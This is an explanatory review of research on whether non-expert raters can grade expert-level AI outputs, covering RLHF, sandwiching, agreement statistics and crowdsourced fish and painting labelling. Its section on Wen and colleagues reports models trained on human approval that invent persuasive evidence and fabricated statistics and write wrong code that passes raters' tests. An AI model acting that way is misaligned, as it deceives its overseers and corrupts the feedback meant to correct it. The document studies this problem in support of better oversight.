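# Whether Non-Expert Raters Can Judge Expert-Level AI Outputs Using Peer Labels and Social Signals

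## What is a non-expert rater asked to do, and what information can help?

Companies that develop AI language models pay people to rate what the models write. A rater reads a question and one or more answers, then records which answer is better or whether an answer is correct. Developers use the ratings to train new models and compare existing ones. The models now write about medicine, law, mathematics and software at a level that most raters could not reach. Many ratings therefore come from non-expert raters, who lack the training to produce or check the answers they rate without help. One cheap remedy would be to show each rater what other raters thought of the same answer. Researchers do not yet know whether this would bring the ratings closer to a specialist's.

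Suppose a patient asks whether Paxlovid, a COVID-19 antiviral, interacts with verapamil, a drug for high blood pressure. Answer A is that no interaction has been reported. Answer B is that the two drugs can interact and that blood pressure may fall too far. A rater with no medical training has to pick the better answer. The rater can judge the tone of each answer and whether it addresses the question. To decide whether the drugs interact, the rater can look it up, guess, or go by which answer sounds more confident. PR Newswire's *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients* (2023) reports that pharmacists at Long Island University put this question to the free version of ChatGPT and got answer A. The pharmacists' own view is close to answer B. Citations would not have helped the rater much, because that version of ChatGPT, now long out of date, gave references in only eight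 of its 39 answers, and all eight included references to works that do not exist.

Raters cannot always leave a question to someone better qualified. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report about contractors who evaluate Google's Gemini models. Earlier guidelines let them skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise", but new ones reportedly told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Google replied that raters also assess style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but are used in aggregate to help measure how well its systems work.

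### How developers use the ratings

The best-known use in training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano and colleagues pioneered it in 2017 on Atari games and robotic agents, and Ouyang and colleagues scaled it up to language models in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to imitate example answers. Raters then compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the raters will prefer. Finally, developers adjust the language model to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version from the first step.

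The reward model assigns a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual link between scores and choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A rater has a 50% chance of preferring either answer when their scores are equal, and a 73% chance of preferring an answer that leads by one point. The formula doesn't account for whether either answer is true. If 70% of raters pick answer A in the drug case, the scores that best fit their choices put A about 0.85 points ahead of B. The last step then pushes the language model towards telling patients that there is no interaction. Some newer methods don't use a separate reward model, but they learn from the same kind of comparison.

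*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, treats human preferences as noisy and varied observations of some underlying measure of quality. Ordinary noise averages out as comparisons accumulate, but a shared error, a mistake that many raters make for the same reason, remains however many raters a company hires. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn that once models become too capable for people to evaluate, unreliable feedback may reward answers that only look good.

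Part of the difficulty is that RLHF collects preferences rather than judgements of correctness. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes preference data as a proxy that developers rely on because nobody can write down exactly what people want from a model. The proxy works well for tone or length, which are mostly matters of taste, but the drug question has a factual answer that doesn't depend on what raters like. A rater comparing two wrong answers also has to choose one, and the record doesn't show that both were wrong.

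Developers who want to know whether answers are correct have to ask raters to judge correctness. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked answers from AI models as correct or incorrect, or chose "abstain" if they lacked the expertise to judge. Grading an answer differs from answering the question. To answer the drug question, a person must know, or find out, what the two drugs do together, whereas someone grading answer B already has a specific claim to look up. That can make grading easier, but the answer's fluent writing may also sway the grader. Scores on the two tasks aren't directly comparable either, because blind guessing gets 25% on a four-option exam question and 50% on a correct-or-incorrect grade when correct and incorrect answers are equally common. An experiment in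 which lay people answer exam questions well with some kind of help is therefore indirect evidence about how well they would grade.

### Working alone, with peers, with a reference answer or with an AI system

A rater who works alone makes an independent judgement, meaning they judge before seeing anyone else's judgement. They can still use outside resources. Jain and colleagues asked 475 people, recruited online without regard to fact-checking skill, to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. These raters could search the web, and their ratings matched the study's trusted labels 75.1% of the time on average.

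Now suppose the interface in the drug case also shows that seven of nine earlier raters chose answer A. Each of those choices is a peer label, which is a judgement of the same item by another rater of similar standing. Peer labels are one kind of social signal, a cue about what others think of an item or a rater, such as a vote count, a comment or a reputation score. How strongly the seven votes support answer A depends on how the raters made their choices. If each rater checked a drug database, the votes would be strong evidence. If the first rater guessed and the next six followed, the votes would be no better evidence than one guess. Researchers call this the bandwagon effect, the tendency to choose a label because others are reported to have chosen it. The seven raters could also all be wrong without influencing one another, because answer A sounded confident to each of them.

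Peer judgements can also help without any rater seeing them. Aggregation combines several raters' labels into one, by majority vote or by a model that gives some raters more weight. When Jain and colleagues took the majority vote on each sentence, from about five or six ratings, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 80.6%. If five raters were each right 75% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. Uneven numbers of ratings and the study's rule for ties may explain some of the shortfall, but most of it is more likely due to certain sentences misleading many raters at once. Any scheme that shows raters one another's labels starts with the same mistakes, so the gain from voting is the baseline it has to beat.

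A reference answer is an answer accepted as correct in advance, against which a rater can compare an output. If the rater has one for the drug question, the task is largely to read answer A and check whether it agrees with the reference or contradicts it. But someone has to produce the reference first. In the Long Island study, the pharmacists researched and answered 45 questions, and a second investigator reviewed each answer. They then dropped six questions because the literature was too thin to support a response. A lay rater would most want help with questions like those six, but they have no reference answer. Reference answers can also be wrong.

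The remaining source of help is an AI system, which might find relevant web pages, point out flaws in an answer, or give a verdict. Jain and colleagues tested ten versions of such an assistant, which differed in how much of its evidence, reasoning and conclusions the raters saw. A rater can adopt a bare AI verdict without checking anything, just as with a peer label, but still has to reach a verdict from search results. When raters have several aids at once, an experiment has to vary them separately to show which one made the difference.

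### Scalable oversight and the sandwiching design

AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge well unaided. Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also suggest merely covering a large number of outputs. These methods are hard to test because we can't tell whether a method worked if nobody can check the outputs.

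Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this in 2021, called sandwiching, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) turned it into an experimental programme. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than a specialist. Non-experts then use the oversight method under test to try to get reliable work out of the model, without help from specialists or access to anything specialists have written. They stop when they are convinced that they have succeeded. Experts then score the result and compare it with what the model does under expert supervision. The researchers revise the method and repeat the cycle. The paper uses an example from Cotra in which people with no clinical training try to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, and may not consult a clinician or the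 medical literature.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler experiment than this. Their participants could only chat with a fixed model, and an existing answer key took the place of the experts. They also answered multiple-choice questions rather than grading finished outputs as a rater would. Participants did better with the chatbot than without it, whereas the two later studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no overall advantage for the help they tested.

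Whether someone is a non-expert depends on the task. In the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, five people worked on each of two sets of questions, and in each group one person did far better unaided than the other four, scoring 84% against 57% on the exam questions. The researchers left these two people out of the results because they already outperformed the model, and the experiment was meant to test oversight by people who know less than the model does. Researchers who recruit from the general public without measuring unaided performance may have a few experts in their sample without knowing it.

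The design is still in use. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a user without enough software expertise directs a model that drafts a requirements document, and an expert who took no part in the drafting evaluates it. The description most relevant to rating is in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023), which treats sandwiching as a search for techniques that help non-experts give labels very similar to those of experts. Peer labels are an obvious candidate, but nobody seems to have tested whether they help lay raters judge expert-level AI outputs. The evidence for or against them has to come from related tasks, such as tagging images, classifying galaxies or checking news, and any conclusion drawn from those tasks about AI outputs is an inference.

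### Why expert labels are the yardstick, and where they fall short

An expert label is a qualified specialist's judgement of an item. Sandwiching treats it as the upper bound on the quality of supervision because specialists can check things that non-experts can't. Expert labels are also the only option for many open-ended answers. For example, two correct replies to the drug question may have almost no wording in common, so a computer can't mark them by matching text.

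Specialists also disagree fairly often, though. In the study by Philipp and colleagues, the ten physicians independently judged five AI answers to each of 200 shared questions, with a reference answer on the screen. Two physicians gave the same verdict on an answer 84.1% of the time on average. Each physician agreed with the majority of the other nine 88.3% of the time on average, which is a more sensible target for a lay rater than 100%. Across the full set of questions, the typical physician's abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest to 13.7% on the hardest.

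*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines the causes of disagreement in a much larger collection of 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met set criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Differences in strictness between physicians explain little of this, since the identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in labels. Most of the variation, 81.8%, was specific to the case and went unexplained. Physicians tended to agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and to divide over borderline ones, though this is partly because the measure of quality came from the same labels. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Even missing context explained only about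 3% of the variation, so better questions would remove at most a small part of the disagreement. A lay rater who disagrees with a single expert's label on a borderline answer is therefore not necessarily wrong.

### Accuracy, false acceptance and kappa

Accuracy is the share of outputs on which the rater's label matches the expert label or reference answer. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, note that agreement with a gold standard is often called validity, and agreement between two raters reliability. Raters can be highly reliable but not at all valid, as when everyone in the drug case picks answer A.

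The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters mark as correct. It isolates the mistake that does the damage in the drug case. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, or between a rater and an expert, corrected for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often the rater and the expert use each label. If an expert judges 90 of 100 outputs correct and a rater marks all 100 "correct" without reading them, they agree on 90 outputs, so the rater's accuracy is 90%. The rater says "correct" 100% of the time and the expert 90% of the time, so chance agreement is 1.0 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. Kappa is (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0. The rater accepts all ten wrong outputs, so the false acceptance rate is 100%.

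A second rater does read the outputs, and catches eight of the ten wrong ones but mistakenly rejects eight of the 90 good ones. This rater is also right 90 times out of 100.

| | Marks everything "correct" | Reads and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| False acceptance rate | 100% | 20% |
| Good outputs rejected | 0% | 9% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.56 |

Kappa separates the two raters where accuracy cannot, but it depends heavily on how common each label is. Shankar and Bangdiwala constructed tables in which two raters agree on 90 of 100 items, yet kappa ranges from −0.05 to 0.74. Kappa is lowest when all 90 agreements are "yes" and highest when 70 are "yes" and 20 are "no". *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* reports critics' objection that kappa gives no credit to raters who agree because they correctly recognised that most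 items belong to one class. The ten physicians' 84.1% agreement corresponds to an average kappa of 0.612. The gap between the two measures was widest for the two weakest AI models, which answered correctly only about 14% and 17% of the time.

A kappa from a batch of mostly correct outputs is therefore not comparable with one from an even mix of correct and wrong outputs. The false acceptance rate does not have this problem because it is calculated only from wrong outputs. But a rater can score zero by rejecting everything, so the rate means little without the share of correct outputs that the same rater rejected.

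## How well do non-experts grade technical AI outputs on their own?

Non-experts who grade technical answers alone accept many of the wrong ones. In the experiments that measured this most directly, raters with three to ten minutes per answer approved between 30% and 70% of the incorrect outputs, depending on the task and on how the researchers had trained the model. Peer labels would have to improve on this baseline, which is rough because much of the evidence comes from models several generations old and only some of the studies had non-experts and experts grade the same outputs.

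### Lay people and physicians on the same medical answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) is the study closest to the drug example. The researchers collected 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a site where doctors reply to the public, and had the language model GPT-3 answer them. Four physicians said whether each AI answer was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"), and the researchers used these verdicts to sort the answers into high-accuracy and low-accuracy groups. In one experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten questions with answers, without knowing who had written the answers, and said whether each answer was valid.

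The lay raters called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones, and 81% of the doctors' answers, the lowest share of the three. So they noticed some difference between the better and worse AI answers, but the gap in their ratings was only eight percentage points.

The 87% includes some answers that were doubtful rather than wrong, so it is not quite a false acceptance rate. An answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" could land in the low-accuracy group. The physicians may also have been too harsh. In Shekar and colleagues' study, physicians who knew the source of each answer rated the AI answers as less accurate than the doctors' answers, while the ratings of six others who did not know the source showed no significant difference. Three of the four physicians whose ratings defined "low accuracy" were in the group that knew the source. Part of the gap between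 lay and expert grades could therefore come from the physicians' distrust of AI.

The three groups of answers did not differ significantly in word count or readability score, so length doesn't explain why the public liked the AI answers. Participants did find the AI answers clearer, rating them about 4.5 out of 5 for clarity, against 4.0 for the doctors' answers. Some of the doctors had evidently typed in a hurry, and one answer, about taping an athlete's fingers, contains several spelling mistakes.

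Newer models make fewer medical errors than GPT-3. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a recent systematic review, reports that clinicians generally found occasional inaccuracies but no major harmful errors in the AI answers they checked. Patients often appreciated the extra detail in AI answers, which tended to be longer than physicians'. Better models also make careless raters look more accurate, because a rater who approves everything will be correct whenever the AI's answer is right.

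*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) had experts and non-experts score AI analyses of gene-activity data from lung cancer. It measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when differences in scores come from the outputs and near 0 when they come from the raters. Non-experts reached 0.11 on overall quality and 0.45 on perceived risk, while the two experts reached only −0.15 on overall quality. The experts' scores differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point gap between the two kinds of AI system being compared. Because the experts disagreed this much and the sample was small, we can't tell from this study how good the non-experts' grades were.

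### Checking against a known answer

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions intended to be "Google-proof", meaning hard to answer with a web search. The questions have an answer key, so researchers can score responses without relying on the opinions of a few specialists. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with PhDs score 65%, and skilled non-experts score 34% even with web access. Random guessing would score 25%. These people were answering questions rather than grading, but the results show that capable outsiders may gain little from searching when the material is hard enough.

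AI models have since outscored both groups. Artificial Analysis puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on the 198 hardest questions, which leaves about seven wrong answers. A non-expert grading the model could trust it and accept all seven mistakes, or reject every answer that differed from their own. At 34% accuracy, the second method would reject roughly two thirds of the correct answers.

A real grader would usually see the model's reasoning as well, which could expose a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) treats how well the reasoning exposes mistakes as a separate quality of the answer. In its human study, 19 undergraduates judged AI answers to 40 problems at the level of American school mathematics competitions. They saw only the answer for some problems and both the answer and its justification for others. The study used their judgements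 to find AI raters that behave like people.

The best measurements of false acceptance come from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether training a model on human approval makes its mistakes harder to catch. In the reading task, 35 freelancers, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, each saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, too little time to properly read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. These raters lacked time rather than training, so they count as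 non-experts only loosely. People who could not read code at all would presumably do worse on the programming task.

The raters judged outputs from each model before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. The researchers calculated the false acceptance rate from questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and source of the reward | False acceptance, before → after RLHF | All judgements that were wrong, before → after |
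|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

RLHF raised the share of outputs that raters approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models hardly improved at either task. In the first row, the raters ended up being wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

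These rates affect whether pooling labels helps. Suppose five raters judge each wrong output, their mistakes are unrelated and all the outputs are equally hard. For the programs written before RLHF, a majority vote would cut false acceptance from about 30% to 16%. After RLHF, it would only cut it from 48% to 46%. On the reading task with the general reward, the vote would raise false acceptance from 70% to 84%, because voting amplifies whichever verdict raters are more likely to give individually. A rater who saw those votes before deciding would usually see a majority for the wrong answer.

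On the programming task, raters spent slightly longer on the model's outputs after it was trained (558 seconds against 540 before) and wrote slightly more tests, so their errors were not simply due to laziness. The errors were also not limited to a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors after the model's training, depending on the setup. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, and those models' mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than further training as such.

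Training changed the models' wrong answers in ways that defeated the raters' usual checks. Before training, the model might start by defending one answer and finish by defending the other, which is easy to notice. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and it invented more persuasive evidence. In one case it made up economic statistics, which the rater cited as a reason for agreeing. In the programming task, wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote before training, but afterwards they could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. They were also harder to read, so raters relied more on those tests.

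No large enough collection of human ratings existed for programming, so the researchers imitated their raters' habits by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the raters' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63), so it seems a fair substitute. A more serious limit is that both models had only about seven billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The experiment shows that ordinary training on approval can have this effect, but not how large the effect is in today's systems. Developers can also run thorough automatic tests on code, which they can't do for most medical advice.

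### What raters go by when they cannot check

Checking an answer takes knowledge or time, but anyone can immediately see its tone, length and fluency, and whether it cites sources, even if those sources don't exist. Raters who can't check the content have to rely on these surface cues. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) reports interviews with ChatGPT users who described both ways of spotting errors. One said they noticed an incorrect point when they had already been researching the topic. Another could sometimes tell because "that was a weird way to say it". Odd wording can't help raters find errors when a model writes wrong answers as smoothly as right ones.

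*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested one of these cues, an assertive tone. Models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to sound either unsure or authoritative. Crowdworkers then marked each output for errors, and the researchers marked 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

| Instruction to the model | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the authors |
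|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd raters reported more than half as many errors as the authors did in the cautious outputs, but fewer than a tenth as many in the assertive ones. By the authors' count, the assertive outputs contained more errors, so a confident tone was a misleading sign of accuracy. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The authors' marks are not an unbiased standard, because they knew what they were testing. The sample was also small, with 300 outputs spread over five writing styles, or only a few dozen in each. The material wasn't especially technical, so applying the result to medicine or law is an inference, though lay raters would have even less chance of catching an error there.

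The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 per pair of outputs and a median of more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. A low-paid rater may be able to find an error but not have the time to look for it.

Carelessness alone can ruin a set of ratings. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports spending almost £800 on crowd ratings of summaries, but only 24% of the crowdworkers passed an attention check designed to be simple and visible. The raters in Hosking and colleagues' study were much more attentive. When shown a response that belonged to a different prompt, they scored it lower than the genuine one over 97% of the time. Yet they also marked the misplaced responses down for factual errors, although being paired with the wrong prompt doesn't make a response less accurate.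 They seem to have formed an overall impression first and let it influence their specific judgements. Attention checks therefore remove careless raters but don't show that the remaining raters can judge accuracy.

Experts often know what an answer should contain. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists assessed AI answers about papers they had written. One question asked how a team had tested an array of microphones before deploying it. The AI described a test in which eight of the 185 microphones needed replacing. A specialist in language models noticed that the answer lacked detail and left out something crucial, but the scientist saw that it had skipped the main initial test, which produced most of the lessons for improving the array, and marked a mistake in the order of events. No rater could have inferred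 these problems from the answer's wording.

These cues do more damage once developers train on the ratings. If raters tend to choose the more assertive of two answers, the reward model will score assertive answers higher. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an output seemed and its overall quality score. Factual errors lowered the quality score much less than a refusal to answer did. Raters also preferred longer outputs, until they became repetitive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it can't isolate the effect of RLHF because the models differed in other ways too. The experiment by Wen and colleagues gives stronger evidence because it compared the same model before and after training.

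### Where lay raters match specialists

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) found in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* that lay raters do much better on some questions than on others. They compared how communication experts, crowdworkers and language models scored the replies in 200 conversations where one party describes a personal problem and the other offers support. People wrote all the supportive replies, so the study is only indirect evidence about grading AI outputs.

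The raters answered 21 questions, such as whether a reply showed warmth or gave unsolicited advice. Agreement among the three experts, all co-authors of the paper, had a median kappa of 0.58, using a version of kappa that penalizes near misses less. The median between crowdworkers and experts was 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20, but 0.33 is the median of its published results.) Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.60. Crowdworkers also scored more generously, averaging higher than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

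The sharpest disagreement was over dismissive replies in conversations about problems at work. In 48% of the conversations where the median expert called a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker read it as validating or understanding. The three experts never split this way. One such reply told the other person that "we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something that happens to everyone. Four crowdworkers each described it differently, and only one chose "dismissive". The 48% is higher than a single crowdworker's error rate because each conversation had between two and eleven crowd raters, and one unusual reading was enough to count.

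The crowd agreed with the median expert score at least as well as the experts agreed with each other on four questions: whether a reply was warm, relevant and fluent, and whether it conveyed an understanding of the other person. On warmth, the crowd's kappa with the median expert score was 0.70, while pairs of experts typically reached 0.53. On understanding, the experts hardly agreed among themselves. The comparison slightly favours the crowd, because the median of three experts' scores is less noisy than a single expert's score. But warmth and relevance are visible in the reply itself and need little training to recognise, much like the tone and format of a technical answer.

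Looking facts up can also work when the claims are ordinary. Online recruits with web search in the Google DeepMind study were right about three quarters of the time, while non-experts who could also search got about a third of the GPQA questions right. The subject matter probably explains much of that gap, although the studies also used different formats and different kinds of people.

Experts aren't always the right standard, either. In one set of conversations, the people who had asked for support also answered six of the nine rating questions about the replies they received. The crowd's scores agreed with theirs better than the experts' did (median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that politeness raised both sets of scores. But if the aim is to learn whether someone felt understood, that person's opinion surely matters. The drug example is different, because reassuring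 the patient doesn't make the two drugs safe to combine.

### How far specialists agree with one another

Specialists outside medicine also disagree about AI outputs. In *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (2026), three specialists graded records of the steps an AI system took to answer questions with maps and satellite data. They compared each record with an agreed model solution and had only three grades to choose from. Their agreement was 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

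Experts have even fewer firm criteria to rely on when the outputs are open-ended. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI compared pairs of AI-written research reports. They chose the same report as an AI judge 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Two experts agreed with each other less than 68% of the time.

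Experts sometimes apply different standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three mental-health experts scored an AI system's responses on qualities such as empathy and keeping appropriate boundaries. The first expert gave 170 responses a 4 for boundaries, and the third gave 163 of those a 2. Averaging those two scores would produce a 3, which reflects neither expert's judgment. Differences in strictness mattered much less among the HealthBench physicians, perhaps because they checked answers against set criteria.

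Experts also miss errors. Scientists assessing answers about their own papers missed some mistakes, particularly subtle fabrications and faulty citations, until Martin-Boyle and colleagues gave them a list of common error types. In an older experiment, *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether they were told it came from an AI system or a person. Those with less expertise in the task were more likely to follow the advice they received.

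Giving lay raters the specialists' own rules may not be enough, because specialists may not be able to write down everything they do. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who had scored AI-generated business proposals. It tested how well a small language model could reproduce each expert's scores, first using only the expert's professional background and then adding the scoring criteria the expert had written down. With the criteria, the model matched seven of the nine experts less well. The experts described their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising, and a person might use the same criteria better than a small model did.

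## What do social tagging projects show about non-experts doing expert work?

In social tagging, ordinary users attach labels to photographs, songs or web pages. Some researchers have adapted it to collect labels that normally require a specialist, often by turning the work into a game. In one fish identification game, untrained players agreed with marine biologists about as well as the biologists agreed with one another. But the researchers had first turned the task into comparing pictures, and the players learned from labels the biologists had supplied. Both conditions are hard to reproduce when raters grade AI answers.

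### From free tags to matching

On open tagging sites, users choose their own words. Thomas Vander Wal coined the term "folksonomy" in 2004 for the classification that emerges from their choices. *The Wisdom of the Few?* (Lorince, Zorowitz and colleagues, 2015) examines three such sites. On Flickr, people mostly tag their own photos. On Last.fm (music) and Delicious (web bookmarks), many people tag the same item, and the site shows each of them the five most popular tags so far. Those tags are peer labels, and users can accept them as they are, so a tag's popularity may reflect copying as well as independent agreement. A small minority of enthusiasts produced most of the tags on all three sites, and only about 28% of the Last.fm users in the sample had ever tagged anything.

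Free tags rarely supply technical names, because most people can tag a photo "fish" or "blue" but can't name the species. Games that reward agreement don't solve this. A 2011 report by Fish4Knowledge, a European project to identify fish in underwater video, describes the ESP and Peekaboom games, which pair strangers at random and have them guess each other's labels. The players can easily agree on "fish" but will hardly ever agree on a Latin name that neither knows.

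The Fish4Knowledge researchers instead changed the task from naming fish to matching pictures. According to slides by He (2012), *Experts, non-experts and automatic methods in crowdsourcing for wildlife image annotation*, they assumed that non-experts can't name a fish but may be able to tell whether two fish look alike. A biologist or a textbook provides a picture of each species, and the researchers narrow these down to a handful of candidates for each new image. The player picks the candidate that looks most like the fish in the image, and the computer records the name attached to that picture. The player doesn't need to know the name because the pictures and the shortlist already contain the expert knowledge. This also avoids asking specialists to write down rules for what they do.

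### Matching fish to textbook pictures

He, van Ossenbruggen and de Vries (2013), in *Do you need experts in the crowd?*, tested this idea on 190 images from cameras on Taiwanese coral reefs. Three marine biologists with 10 to 30 years' experience of these fish first labelled every image, and they found it hard too. According to He's slides, all three gave the same name for only 56.3% of the images, and at least two agreed on 82.6%. The biologists blamed low resolution and the number of very similar species. For example, they normally tell *Chromis chrysura* from *Chromis margaritifer* by body size, but a fish's size on screen depends on its distance from the camera.

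Players saw each image next to seven textbook pictures, mostly of similar-looking species. They clicked the picture that seemed to show the same species, or "others" if none did. Each click earned between zero and three points, one for every biologist who had given the image that label. A session covered 50 images and took five to ten minutes. In the first experiment, where the correct picture was always shown, 22 players completed 72 sessions, and the researchers took the most popular label for each image. In the second, they removed the correct picture for 25% of the images. The table shows the range of Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, for species and for the broader biological family.

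| Who is being compared | Species | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with one another | 0.48 to 0.67 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Players' majority with each biologist, right candidate always shown | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.72 to 0.83 |
| New players' majority with each biologist, right candidate sometimes missing | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.68 to 0.73 |

This doesn't mean that a typical player was as good as a biologist, because the players' label pooled about 19 judgements per image, while each biologist worked alone. The biologists also had to come up with a name, while the players chose from a short list, which in the first experiment always contained the biologists' answers.

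The scoring also helped the players. After the first 12 images in a session, the game repeated an earlier image about half the time. So for roughly 19 of the 50 labels in each session, the player had already seen one of their own answers for that image scored against the biologists' labels. The number of labels per image implies that the majority vote included these repeats, so part of the agreement reflects players remembering what had scored well.

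He and colleagues also used a measure from research on search engines, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which compares a ranking with the best possible one. They ranked the candidates for each image by the number of players who chose them. NDCG@1 looks only at the candidate at the top of that ranking:

NDCG@1 = biologists who chose the players' favourite / biologists who chose the best-supported candidate

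If one biologist chose the players' favourite and two chose a different candidate, the score is 0.5. The average score was 0.84 when the right candidate was always shown and 0.72 for new players in the second experiment. The new players were therefore more easily misled when the screen showed a similar species but not the right one. NDCG@5, which covers the top five candidates and gives less weight to lower places, fell from 0.88 to 0.77.

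Most of these new players tried only one session, so they had less practice than the players in the first experiment. The researchers therefore compared only first sessions and reported the same drop, but all eight published figures for this comparison are identical to those for the full data, which may be a copying error. Four people who had played in the first experiment scored 0.88 in the second, so practice may help players cope with a missing candidate. However, that is too few people to be sure, and they may have been unusually keen.

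Players improved with practice. Each choice was scored as a fraction of the most points available for that image, and each player's scores were combined into a running average. When the right candidate was always shown, the average rose from 0.30 the first time a player saw an image to 0.51 by the fourth. Players may simply have remembered the right picture. But the average also rose across different images of the same species, from 0.42 on the first image to 0.59 by the tenth and 0.70 by the twenty-fifth. In the harder version, new players' average rose from 0.37 to 0.62 by the tenth image. These averages include each player's early mistakes, so they understate how well people were doing by the end.

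We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the feedback, because no comparison group played without seeing scores. Players might also have improved because they got used to blurry images.

### Sorting paintings by subject

*Measuring the Effectiveness of Gamesourcing Expert Oil Painting Annotations* (Traub, van Ossenbruggen and colleagues, 2014) adapted the fish game to art history. Museum cataloguers sort paintings into subject types such as landscapes, portraits and allegories, using a standard vocabulary of more than 100 types. Players saw a painting and chose one of five types, each shown with an example painting and a short definition, or "others". The definitions matter because some distinctions are subtle. For instance, a harbour scene is a "marine", but a painting dominated by the water itself is a "seascape".

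Experts at the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam had already labeled the 125 paintings, with one expert per painting. Players got ten points for agreeing with the expert and one point for trying. Most of the 38 players had technical jobs, and most had no background in art history. Random guessing would have been right about 17% of the time.

| | Right type always shown | Right type missing in 25% of cases |
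|---|---|---|
| Players | 21 | 17 |
| Average precision (share of a player's choices matching the expert) | 56% | 37% |
| Kappa, individual judgements | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Kappa, majority vote | 0.87 | 0.55 |

A kappa of 0.65 looks too high for players who were right 56% of the time, since kappa can't be higher than the raw agreement. The likely explanation is that the 56% is an average that weights every player equally, while the kappa is calculated from all the judgements pooled together, and the people who played most tended to be the most accurate. A few keen players therefore had a large influence on the result, much as a few enthusiasts do on open tagging sites.

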